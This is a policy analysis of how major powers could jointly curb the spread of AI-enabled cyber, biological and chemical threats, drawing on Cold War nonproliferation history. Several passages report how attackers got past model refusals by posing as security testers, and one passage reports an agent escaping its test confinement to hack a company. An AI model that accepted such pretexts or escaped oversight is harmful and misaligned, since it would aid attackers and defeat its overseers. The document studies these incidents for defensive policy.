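# How major powers could cooperate to stop the spread of AI-enabled cyber and weapons threats

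## What antiproliferation means and who would take part

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to people or governments that did not have it before. The word is used mainly for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, but policy writers now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. The United States and China compete hard to build the most capable models, but neither gains when a criminal gang or a terrorist network gets hold of one. This shared interest makes cooperation conceivable.

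In this report, "antiproliferation" covers both nonproliferation and counterproliferation, which are older terms. It is not a settled term in the literature. Nonproliferation means the diplomatic, legal and administrative measures that keep others from acquiring a capability, such as treaties and export licences. Counterproliferation means intelligence, law-enforcement and military action to prevent or reverse an acquisition, such as seizing a shipment or disabling a plant.

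Writers on AI use the older terms "non-proliferation" and "counter-proliferation" loosely. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), "non-proliferation" in AI governance usually refers to chips and the export controls on them, though it can extend to trained models, algorithms and data. The paper's precedent for controlling ideas is the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes "counter-proliferation" as a more active way to thwart adversaries who use AI to build threats. It expresses doubt that anyone can currently deny access to AI's insights, since safeguards on models break easily and no country controls what foreign developers release.

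### How a model spreads

A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. The largest freely available models are about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do AI's calculations, but a few can run the finished model. The step that needs the most hardware therefore happens once, in a place that is hard to hide, and copying and running the model afterwards take far less. How much anyone can do to limit a model's spread after training depends on how it spreads.

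Paid access to a hosted model leaves the most control in place. Customers send requests to the company's computers, and the company keeps the weights. It can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, and a government can act through the company. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the US government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks in 2026 by applying export controls to them. Such an order would not stop people from using copies of a model's weights that they already had. But almost anyone can become a customer of a hosted model. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security, puts the price of frontier-level access at several hundred dollars.

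Hosted access also allows distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. When someone distills a competitor's model without permission, the competitor can no longer control the copied capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) later named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory on distillation and described a gray market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide their customers' identities. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless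 and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

The provider can still stop distillation while it is happening. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that jump straight to maximum usage, to alter answers to suspected copiers so that they are less useful as training data, and to share information with cloud platforms and resellers. These measures do not recover answers the copier has already collected.

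Stealing the weights is quicker and more complete. Training a large model normally leaves many copies on many chips, along with saved checkpoints, and Barnett points out that a developer's own staff could extract a copy far more easily than an outsider. If the thieves share the copy only within a small group, the authorities might still stop it from spreading further, but they would find it very hard to prove that they had.

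Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer withdraw or monitor it. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who misuses such a model on rented machines, but nobody can cut off someone who runs it on their own. Open-weight models are also only months behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

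Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that governments can no longer confine AI's offensive cyber abilities to benign users. He seems plainly right about the abilities of models already in circulation. His argument is weaker for unreleased models, where a delay of some months is still possible and may be worthwhile.

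In the last route, a state or company with enough chips and skilled people trains its own model instead of copying one. Whoever controls the supply of chips can hinder this, for instance through export controls. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and are behind because their computing power is limited. Once the model exists, only its developer or the developer's own government can readily stop its use. Controlling chips also becomes less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10,000 GPUs today would need about 370 in three years, for a training run of the same length. At the fastest rate, it would need about 170 after one year.

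### Why a copied file is not like enriched uranium

Much thinking about AI and proliferation borrows from nuclear policy, and the comparison works fairly well for chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Both industries depend on an input that is hard to make, so governments can regulate it.

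Model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder also needs fissile material. Published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the stage that corresponds to enrichment. Theft is also harder to detect, because an inspector can find missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. For the same reason, a state cannot prove that it has given up a model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that chips, too, are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation.

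Some of the nuclear experience may still carry over. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese respondents to Chan, credits three things with keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists: controls on materials, each state's duty to police its own territory, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng warns against applying any of these directly to AI. Controls on an AI model's file have to work before the file leaves the building. But the duty and the shared norm do not depend on inspectors measuring physical material, so they seem better suited to AI than quotas or stock-taking.

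### Whom the measures would target

The clearest targets are non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government. Chan observes that both countries have an interest in protecting their infrastructure and public safety from these actors. Zheng adds that keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals does not require either power to restrain its own AI development, so neither has to weaken its competitive position.

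Another Chinese respondent, Qi Haotian, notes, however, that companies, platforms and individual developers often sit between state and non-state actors. The dispute over distillation is an example, because the American agencies accuse private firms of acting "likely with Chinese government awareness". Before the talks of September 2026, Chinese state television called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", according to the Center for American Progress. Everyone would consider a gang that attacks banks a security threat, but not everyone would say the same of a company that copies a rival's model. A scheme that tried to cover both would probably fail.

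A third state is a country outside the cooperating powers that has a target or an affected computer on its territory. It becomes a target itself if its government seeks the dangerous capability. Agreeing to act against such a state is much harder, because a state that one power considers reckless may be the other's partner. Western analysts commonly group Iran and North Korea with China and Russia as adversaries, as *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* does, and China has a mutual defence treaty with North Korea. Qi objects that restrictions aimed at whole countries could widen the technology gap between rich and poor ones, when many developing countries are exposed to AI-enabled crime and need help against it.

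The remaining target is an AI system acting outside anyone's control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent under test had escaped its confinement and hacked another company (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). A dangerous system that could copy itself from server to server might be extremely difficult to shut down, in Barnett's judgement, and would threaten everybody. The United States and China may therefore share a stronger interest in stopping such a system than in stopping criminals. But it would most likely come from a leading laboratory in one of the two countries, and Beijing probably worries most about an American one, the Center for American Progress suggests. Prevention would then mean slowing or inspecting the laboratories through which the two powers compete. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed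 a pause, saying that China would not pause either.

### Who would take part

Any arrangement has to start with the United States and China, whose companies develop the vast majority of the top models. In May 2026 Bessent spoke of a joint "protocol" to keep the models from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In September the two governments agreed to set up a line for reporting serious AI incidents. It is less clear which officials would do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several American bodies competing to lead and at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other institutions with a stake, none with clear authority to judge the risks of a frontier model.

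Two powers are not enough if criminals can move to whichever country regulates least, which Zheng calls "security arbitrage". The European powers bring technical capacity, such as AISI's testing in Britain. They also bring some common ground, since GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* counts the European Union among the governments coming to agree on the gravest dangers. Russia's role is less clear. It is a major cyber power, and *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* predicts that international efforts will achieve little while the main AI cyber powers resist meaningful limits.

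Russia's consent matters because any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the US, China, Russia, Britain and France) could veto a binding measure on AI. The Council has passed a similar measure for other weapons. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all UN member states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors.

AI companies would also take part, because they hold the model weights and are the first to see suspicious requests. The US government has suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considers this approach too weak after the incidents of July 2026.

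### A ladder of measures

Cooperating with a rival carries its own risks. Jointly testing models for weapons-related abilities can leak national-security information, and a partner can plant a backdoor in jointly built systems, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out. Qi therefore recommends small, separate steps that build working-level trust through practice. It makes sense to order the possible measures by how much each side must reveal and how much damage a mistake would do, starting with the lowest. Before taking the first step, the powers need to agree on which capabilities to restrict, and each has to judge whether the other will keep the agreement.

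The least demanding form of cooperation is sharing warnings. Chan proposes that the two governments exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models, and that they set up emergency lines. These lines would be useful when an attacker makes an attack on one country look like it came from the other. Each government would decide case by case what to disclose, which would limit its exposure.

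The next level up is denying access to chips, weights and hosted models. The measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) include tighter security for weights, controlled access for a limited set of users, restrictions on open release, and models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy is of little use. Each power can do most of this at home, in parallel with the other. They would give up more than they would with a warning, because companies would lose customers and China would have to limit the open releases its global AI strategy is built on.

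The top rung is joint cyber intervention. It relies on interventionist cyber tools, which enter or disrupt someone else's computers without their consent in order to remove a threat. The partners would have to agree on a target and share some of what they know about it, and the computers may well be in a country that has not agreed to take part. Concerns about legality and escalation are therefore greater here than on the lower rungs.

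In a hypothetical "server case", a criminal group runs a capable model without safeguards on rented servers in a third country and uses it to attack banks in both the US and China. Both governments want the attacks to stop, but neither has authority over the country hosting the servers.

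## Deciding which AI capabilities to restrict and for how long

An agreement to restrict "dangerous AI" would be too vague to apply, because the dangerous models are also the useful ones. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for a thief can find it for the bank. Governments would do better to restrict particular abilities at a particular level of skill, such as breaking into a defended network without human help. For each ability they need to answer four questions:

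1. How much does the model add to what an attacker could already do with older models, ordinary software and a search engine? Specialists call this addition "uplift".
2. How far does the harm scale? A method that works on thousands of machines, or a germ that spreads by itself, is worse than one that needs fresh effort for every victim.
3. How soon will anyone be able to get the ability anyway?
4. What do defenders lose if developers withhold it?

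Restricting a capability is probably not worthwhile if it helps attackers only a little or if the harm stays local. A restriction can work only until the capability becomes widely available, and who should keep access in the meantime depends on what defenders would lose without it.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence of uplift is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and stopped hackers who were using its model Claude. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own. The hackers got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm testing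 its clients' defences. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so it is better evidence of what a skilled team can do with a model than of what an ordinary gang can do.

Anthropic could catch the campaign only because it hosted the model and could see every instruction. If the group had run an open-weight model privately, some victims might still have noticed an intruder, but no company would have had a record of the whole operation.

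Hosting a model does not guarantee that misuse is detected, though. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who worked with two ransomware groups and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. The operator used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. The AI carried out the intrusions, and a person approved each step. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request as an authorised security test. The security firm SOCRadar reconstructed this from 8,257 messages in a directory the criminals left exposed.

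The same records suggest some limits to the uplift from AI. SOCRadar considers reused passwords the main factor that extended the attackers' reach, and the attackers' own logs show mixed results against corporate security software. AI seems to have given them speed and volume more than new skill.

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from it to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In an offline test environment and without human input, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page, though an attacker would still have to lure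 victims there. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

A single software flaw can expose many organisations to cyberattacks because so many run the same software. In October 2026 researchers using AI models found two decade-old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had at first seen no attacks using the flaws. Five days later the agency listed them as actively exploited and gave federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

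An attack that spreads without human direction could do even more damage. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt to what it encountered, yet together they did more than $14 billion of damage. Dubber and Lazar worry that states might build autonomous agents to attack power, fuel or water supplies. Such an agent could copy itself onto machines around the world, and defenders would have to find every copy. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. They thought AI tools could already handle almost every stage of an attack, but were weakest at deciding what to do inside a network.

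### How soon cyber abilities spread

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available estimate of how long a restriction on cyber ability can last. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured this lag for the research group Epoch AI with an index that combines many cybersecurity tests into one score. In October 2026 the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. This put it about six to seven months behind the best closed models, which by then had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

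Britain's AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on running the models itself. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice work to problems for people with ten years' experience, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they had no active defenders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of a closed model from four months earlier.

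The gap has changed little since, but the models on both sides of it have improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defences, but neither model finished the hardest one.

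Estimates of how far open models lag in cyber ability are better for this purpose than estimates for general ability, which can differ. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models lagged the closed frontier in general ability by an average of four months from January to May. But the general estimates show how much the gap depends on Chinese developers. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The gap would widen by at most 84 days if only Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, and would not widen if only American developers stopped, because the leading open models are Chinese.

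### What defenders would lose

Defenders have gained a great deal from the same abilities. Mozilla used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations, to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the next version of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that one exercise. An older Claude model had already found 22, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high-severity. According to Anthropic, that was almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. If Anthropic had withheld these models from everyone, the flaws would have remained for attackers to find with an open-weight model some months later.

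The computer scientist Junfeng Yang told Lake that AI has made old vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit but has not sped up defence, because people still have to test and install each fix. Yang thinks AI may eventually automate that too. Until it does, how much early access helps defenders will depend on how quickly they can test and install fixes.

AI cyber capabilities are candidates for restriction because they make attackers more capable and can enable harm on a large scale. But they spread within months, and defenders badly need them, so a permanent ban would fail. A short delay in open release, with early access for the people who maintain important software, is more likely to work.

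### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Uplift is harder to judge for biological weapons, because testers can mostly measure the knowledge a model can provide, not whether a novice could use it in a laboratory. Ignorance has stopped attackers before. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and harmed nobody, because it had grown a strain used for vaccines. An expert adviser would have caught the mistake, and several developers could not rule out that a capable model might do so too.

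Biological weapons could do the most harm of any threat considered here, because a contagious disease spreads without further effort by the attacker. Knowledge of biology is also reaching open-weight models quickly. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks that could serve either research or weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

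Restricting AI help with biological weapons would hurt defenders less than restricting cyber capabilities. Millions of programmers need help with software flaws, but few people need a model's help to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a developer could check who they are. Biological vulnerabilities also take longer to fix, because the human immune system can't be patched like software and a new vaccine has to go through trials. For these reasons, a narrow restriction should last much longer than one on cyber tools, even while it is uncertain how much models help an attacker. It would have to cover open-weight models, since the safeguards on hosted ones don't stop someone who can download GLM-5.2.

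Chemical weapons are a lesser threat than pathogens. A small group can make them, as Aum did for its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people. But the harm grows only with the amount of poison produced, and states already control many of the ingredients. Restrictions should still cover chemical weapons, because a developer that filters requests about pathogens can filter requests about nerve agents with little extra effort.

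The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is material, which a model cannot supply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but finds it at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. A government that already enriches uranium might save some engineering time with a model's help, but it also has its own scientists. Weapon designs belong on the list of restricted capabilities because withholding them hinders defenders almost not at all and the United States already classifies them, but they do not justify delaying a whole model.

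### The argument for adapting instead

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes making good use of "adaptation buffers" instead. The first developer to reach a new ability spends heavily to get there, and others follow as the cost falls. The buffer is the time in between, when society can prepare. Toner considers this strategy more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation. She opposes the argument that governments must keep advanced AI away from people who could use it to attack infrastructure or release new pathogens, because enough of them would want to.

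The computing power needed for a given AI capability shrinks at least threefold each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. A government that wanted to keep a fixed capability out of circulation would therefore have to monitor ever smaller companies and eventually private individuals. The US government lost control of encryption in a similar way. It had a near-monopoly until the 1970s, when academics began to publish encryption methods, and cheap personal computers then made those methods available to everyone. US export controls on encryption had largely collapsed by 2000.

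Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could ban autonomous cyber weapons. These weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and they give small states unusual leverage. Inspection is difficult because a state that reveals the software flaws it exploits can no longer use them. Stolen code also spreads fast. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals used them. Dubber and Lazar conclude that a ban would not bind the criminals and rogue states most willing to take risks, and might make defenders complacent.

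But they still want states to keep such agents away from proxy groups, and researchers to think hard before publishing the weights of models that can carry out whole attacks. They also recommend measures that work even if the ban fails: AI tools for defence, networks divided so that an intruder cannot move freely, and manual controls for water and power systems.

Toner's case against containing a capability permanently is convincing, but it is weaker against delaying one, because the buffer she relies on partly depends on restriction. Closed models stay ahead partly because companies guard their weights and try to stop others from copying their outputs, and the buffer would shrink if they stopped. Adaptation also requires a defence that can catch up. Programmers can repair software in months, but for an engineered disease the buffer might run out long before a defence was ready, in which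 case only restriction would help.

Recent events offer a partial test of how bad wide availability would be. In October 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine had Claude Mythos leaked in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and little had changed a month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerabilities followed, which security experts called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but admits he is nervous. He also doubts that "fine" is the right word for a costly overhaul of how the industry handles software.

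GLM-5.3 was not quite a complete test, since it scored 160 on Epoch's index and Mythos Preview scored 165. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it matches the later Mythos 5 in AISI's trials, but its weights have been public only since November. So far, events have fit predictions of turbulence better than predictions of collapse.

### How long a delay is worth having

Suppose that repairing a certain class of software flaws takes nine months, counted from the day a new closed model can find them. The nine months are an assumption. Epoch's estimate implies that an open-weight model will be able to find the same flaws after about six. For the remaining three months, anyone can download a model that finds flaws which defenders have not finished fixing. Now suppose that governments and companies agree on measures that hold back open-weight models of that level for two more months, which is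 also an assumed figure. The exposure falls to one month. In general,

exposure = repair time − (lag + added delay),

and it cannot fall below zero. The result depends heavily on the lag, as the range of published cyber estimates shows:

| Lag of open-weight models | Exposure with no added delay | Exposure with two months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (AISI's low figure) | 5 months | 3 months |
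| 6 months (Epoch's low figure) | 3 months | 1 month |
| 7 months (high figure of both) | 2 months | none |

A two-month delay would be much longer than any developer has volunteered. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the example, a two-week delay would reduce exposure from three months to two and a half.

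Speeding up repairs by two months would help just as much as the delay, and would not require an agreement with a rival. Governments should therefore compare what each option would require before they negotiate. The nine months must also include the time users take to install the fixes, because GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered.

A delay is useless if it holds up defenders too. If they also get the closed model two months late, they finish in month eleven, but the open-weight model arrives in month eight, so the exposure is three months again. Maintainers of widely used software in both China and the United States need access from the first day, since the two countries run much of the same code.

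The calculation leaves out attackers who do not wait for open weights. The ransomware operator used hosted models, and a state can build its own. A delay also cannot recall a model that has already been released, so in the server case it would affect only the gang's next model. Each restriction should therefore end on a fixed date, or earlier if defenders finish their repairs or tests show that an open-weight model has caught up. Restrictions on help with pathogens are the exception, because the repair may take years.

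## Judging whether rival powers will cooperate

Delaying the release of open-weight models would mostly burden Chinese companies. Beijing would want to know what Washington was giving up in return, and Washington would want to know whether Beijing would enforce the delay. The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar doubts over nuclear weapons. For decades they threatened to destroy each other, yet from the 1960s they also worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

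The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman proposed an explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They called it "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states.

### The theory of superpower collusion

Coe and Vaynman's theory combines two older explanations of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). In the "grand bargain" explanation, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. In the "cartel" explanation, the superpowers forced the treaty on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman think both are incomplete. In their account, most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly. The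 superpowers had to coerce the few that still wanted nuclear weapons, which was feasible only because there were so few of them. The superpowers also had to act together, since otherwise one would have borne the burden of applying pressure while the other took advantage.

In the 1950s, both superpowers shared nuclear technology with their allies, and only afterwards did they jointly create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to monitor such assistance, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Coe and Vaynman argue that well into the 1960s each superpower still saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds after France became a difficult ally for Washington and China broke with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman's data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join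 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or broke it support their theory, and they conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubts that unruly allies were the main reason the superpowers agreed. He thinks they did so because each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany above all. One Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension".

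This disagreement affects how to judge a proposal on AI. If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals that have both suffered from proliferation may come to oppose it generally. If Nuti is right, they will cooperate against the threat each fears most and overlook others when it suits them. The cases below fit Nuti's account of the motives better, though they also show the kind of collusion Coe and Vaynman describe.

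### Two proposals against China that failed

In 1963 the United States asked the Soviet Union to help stop China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the approach from declassified files. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised that if the US bombed Chinese nuclear sites, Soviet cooperation could decide whether China gave in or the conflict escalated. In May President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a "private and serious exchange of views" to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin refused to discuss China and complained instead about the multilateral force, an American plan for NATO-controlled nuclear missiles that would have given West Germany a say in their use.

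Kennedy tried again in July, when he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Harriman was also to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was considering a military strike, but a Pentagon official had already drafted a series of steps that began with political persuasion and ended with joint air strikes.

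Khrushchev was not interested, and the two governments never discussed a joint plan. He would not isolate China while France also rejected the test ban, and he predicted that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained". A Chinese delegation had also just broken off bitter talks with the Soviet leadership, and Burr and Richelson think he could not have politically defended a plan against a fellow communist state.

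Yet Moscow did not want China to have the bomb either. It had already stopped helping the Chinese programme, and that July it agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Kennedy hoped to use to pressure Beijing. Khrushchev would take steps he could justify on other grounds, but he would not openly join the US against China. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the multilateral force, which might have been the concession Khrushchev wanted most. But his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and Washington did not offer it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

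Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. That August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the American record of the conversation. The State Department treated the question as a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took it more seriously, but he also suspected that the Soviets wanted to appear to be secretly consulting Washington. The American research organisation CNA interprets the Soviet hints of a strike as threats meant to push China into negotiating over the border. Burr thinks Davydov may have been intimidating China, testing American reactions, or both.

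The Soviets asked a question but shared no plan, and the Americans did not encourage them. Nixon wanted better relations with China as a counterweight to Moscow, and government consultants urged him to avoid "any whiff of collusion". In January 1970 the American ambassador in Warsaw told a Chinese diplomat that the US would not join "any condominium with the Soviet Union directed against China" (State Department, *Documents on China, 1969–1972*), although the US had proposed something very similar less than seven years earlier.

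A power that proposes joint action also risks its rival revealing the proposal to the target. This risk matters most when the rival may later want the target as a partner. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to want an alliance with the gang in the server case, but either may value its relations with the country where the servers are located.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

The two superpowers had more success with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which each could present as good for everyone. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers, which promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else. Other members promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament, though with no deadline for giving up their weapons.

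Washington had proposed an agreement of this kind, and Moscow responded favourably from August 1962, but the plan for a multilateral force prevented a deal. The US let that plan lapse in the mid-1960s, and the treaty's first article then barred nuclear powers from transferring weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". Giving up the force, a concession Rusk had opposed in 1963, thus helped make a wider agreement possible, which gave Moscow a barrier to a West German bomb and Washington Soviet help in discouraging other countries.

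The superpowers used a mix of "threats and bribes" to get reluctant states to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. But they made exceptions for useful partners. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear India could balance China. The Carter administration set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Even so, of the more than 30 states that have explored building nuclear weapons, only nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with the alliances that protected many of those states.

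### A Soviet warning about South Africa

In August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that South Africa had built a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. He asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a test, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow also warned Britain, France and West Germany. The Soviets did not disclose how they had found the site, according to a newspaper story from that month, Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*.

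The Americans checked Brezhnev's claim. In *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, Christopher (1977) drafted a reply asking for the site's coordinates, size and layout, presumably so that American satellites could find it. Within days the US had its own evidence. According to the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), the secretary of state told the French foreign minister on 14 August that American intelligence had confirmed a facility with many features of a nuclear test site. The day before, an American policy paper published by the National Security Archive (1977) had urged immediate action, even though conclusive evidence seemed unlikely to come soon. Its concerns were a possible test and losing control of the matter to the UN Security Council.

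Moscow had seen the site, but Washington and Paris had more influence over South Africa because they were its main suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials, so they could put pressure on it without any joint operation with the Soviets. The two sides cooperated without becoming friendly. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) records that the Soviet news agency TASS accused the US, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa build the bomb. Allies did not necessarily share more than rivals did. According to the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, the Americans appear to have had similar satellite pictures but told Britain nothing until Brezhnev wrote to its prime minister.

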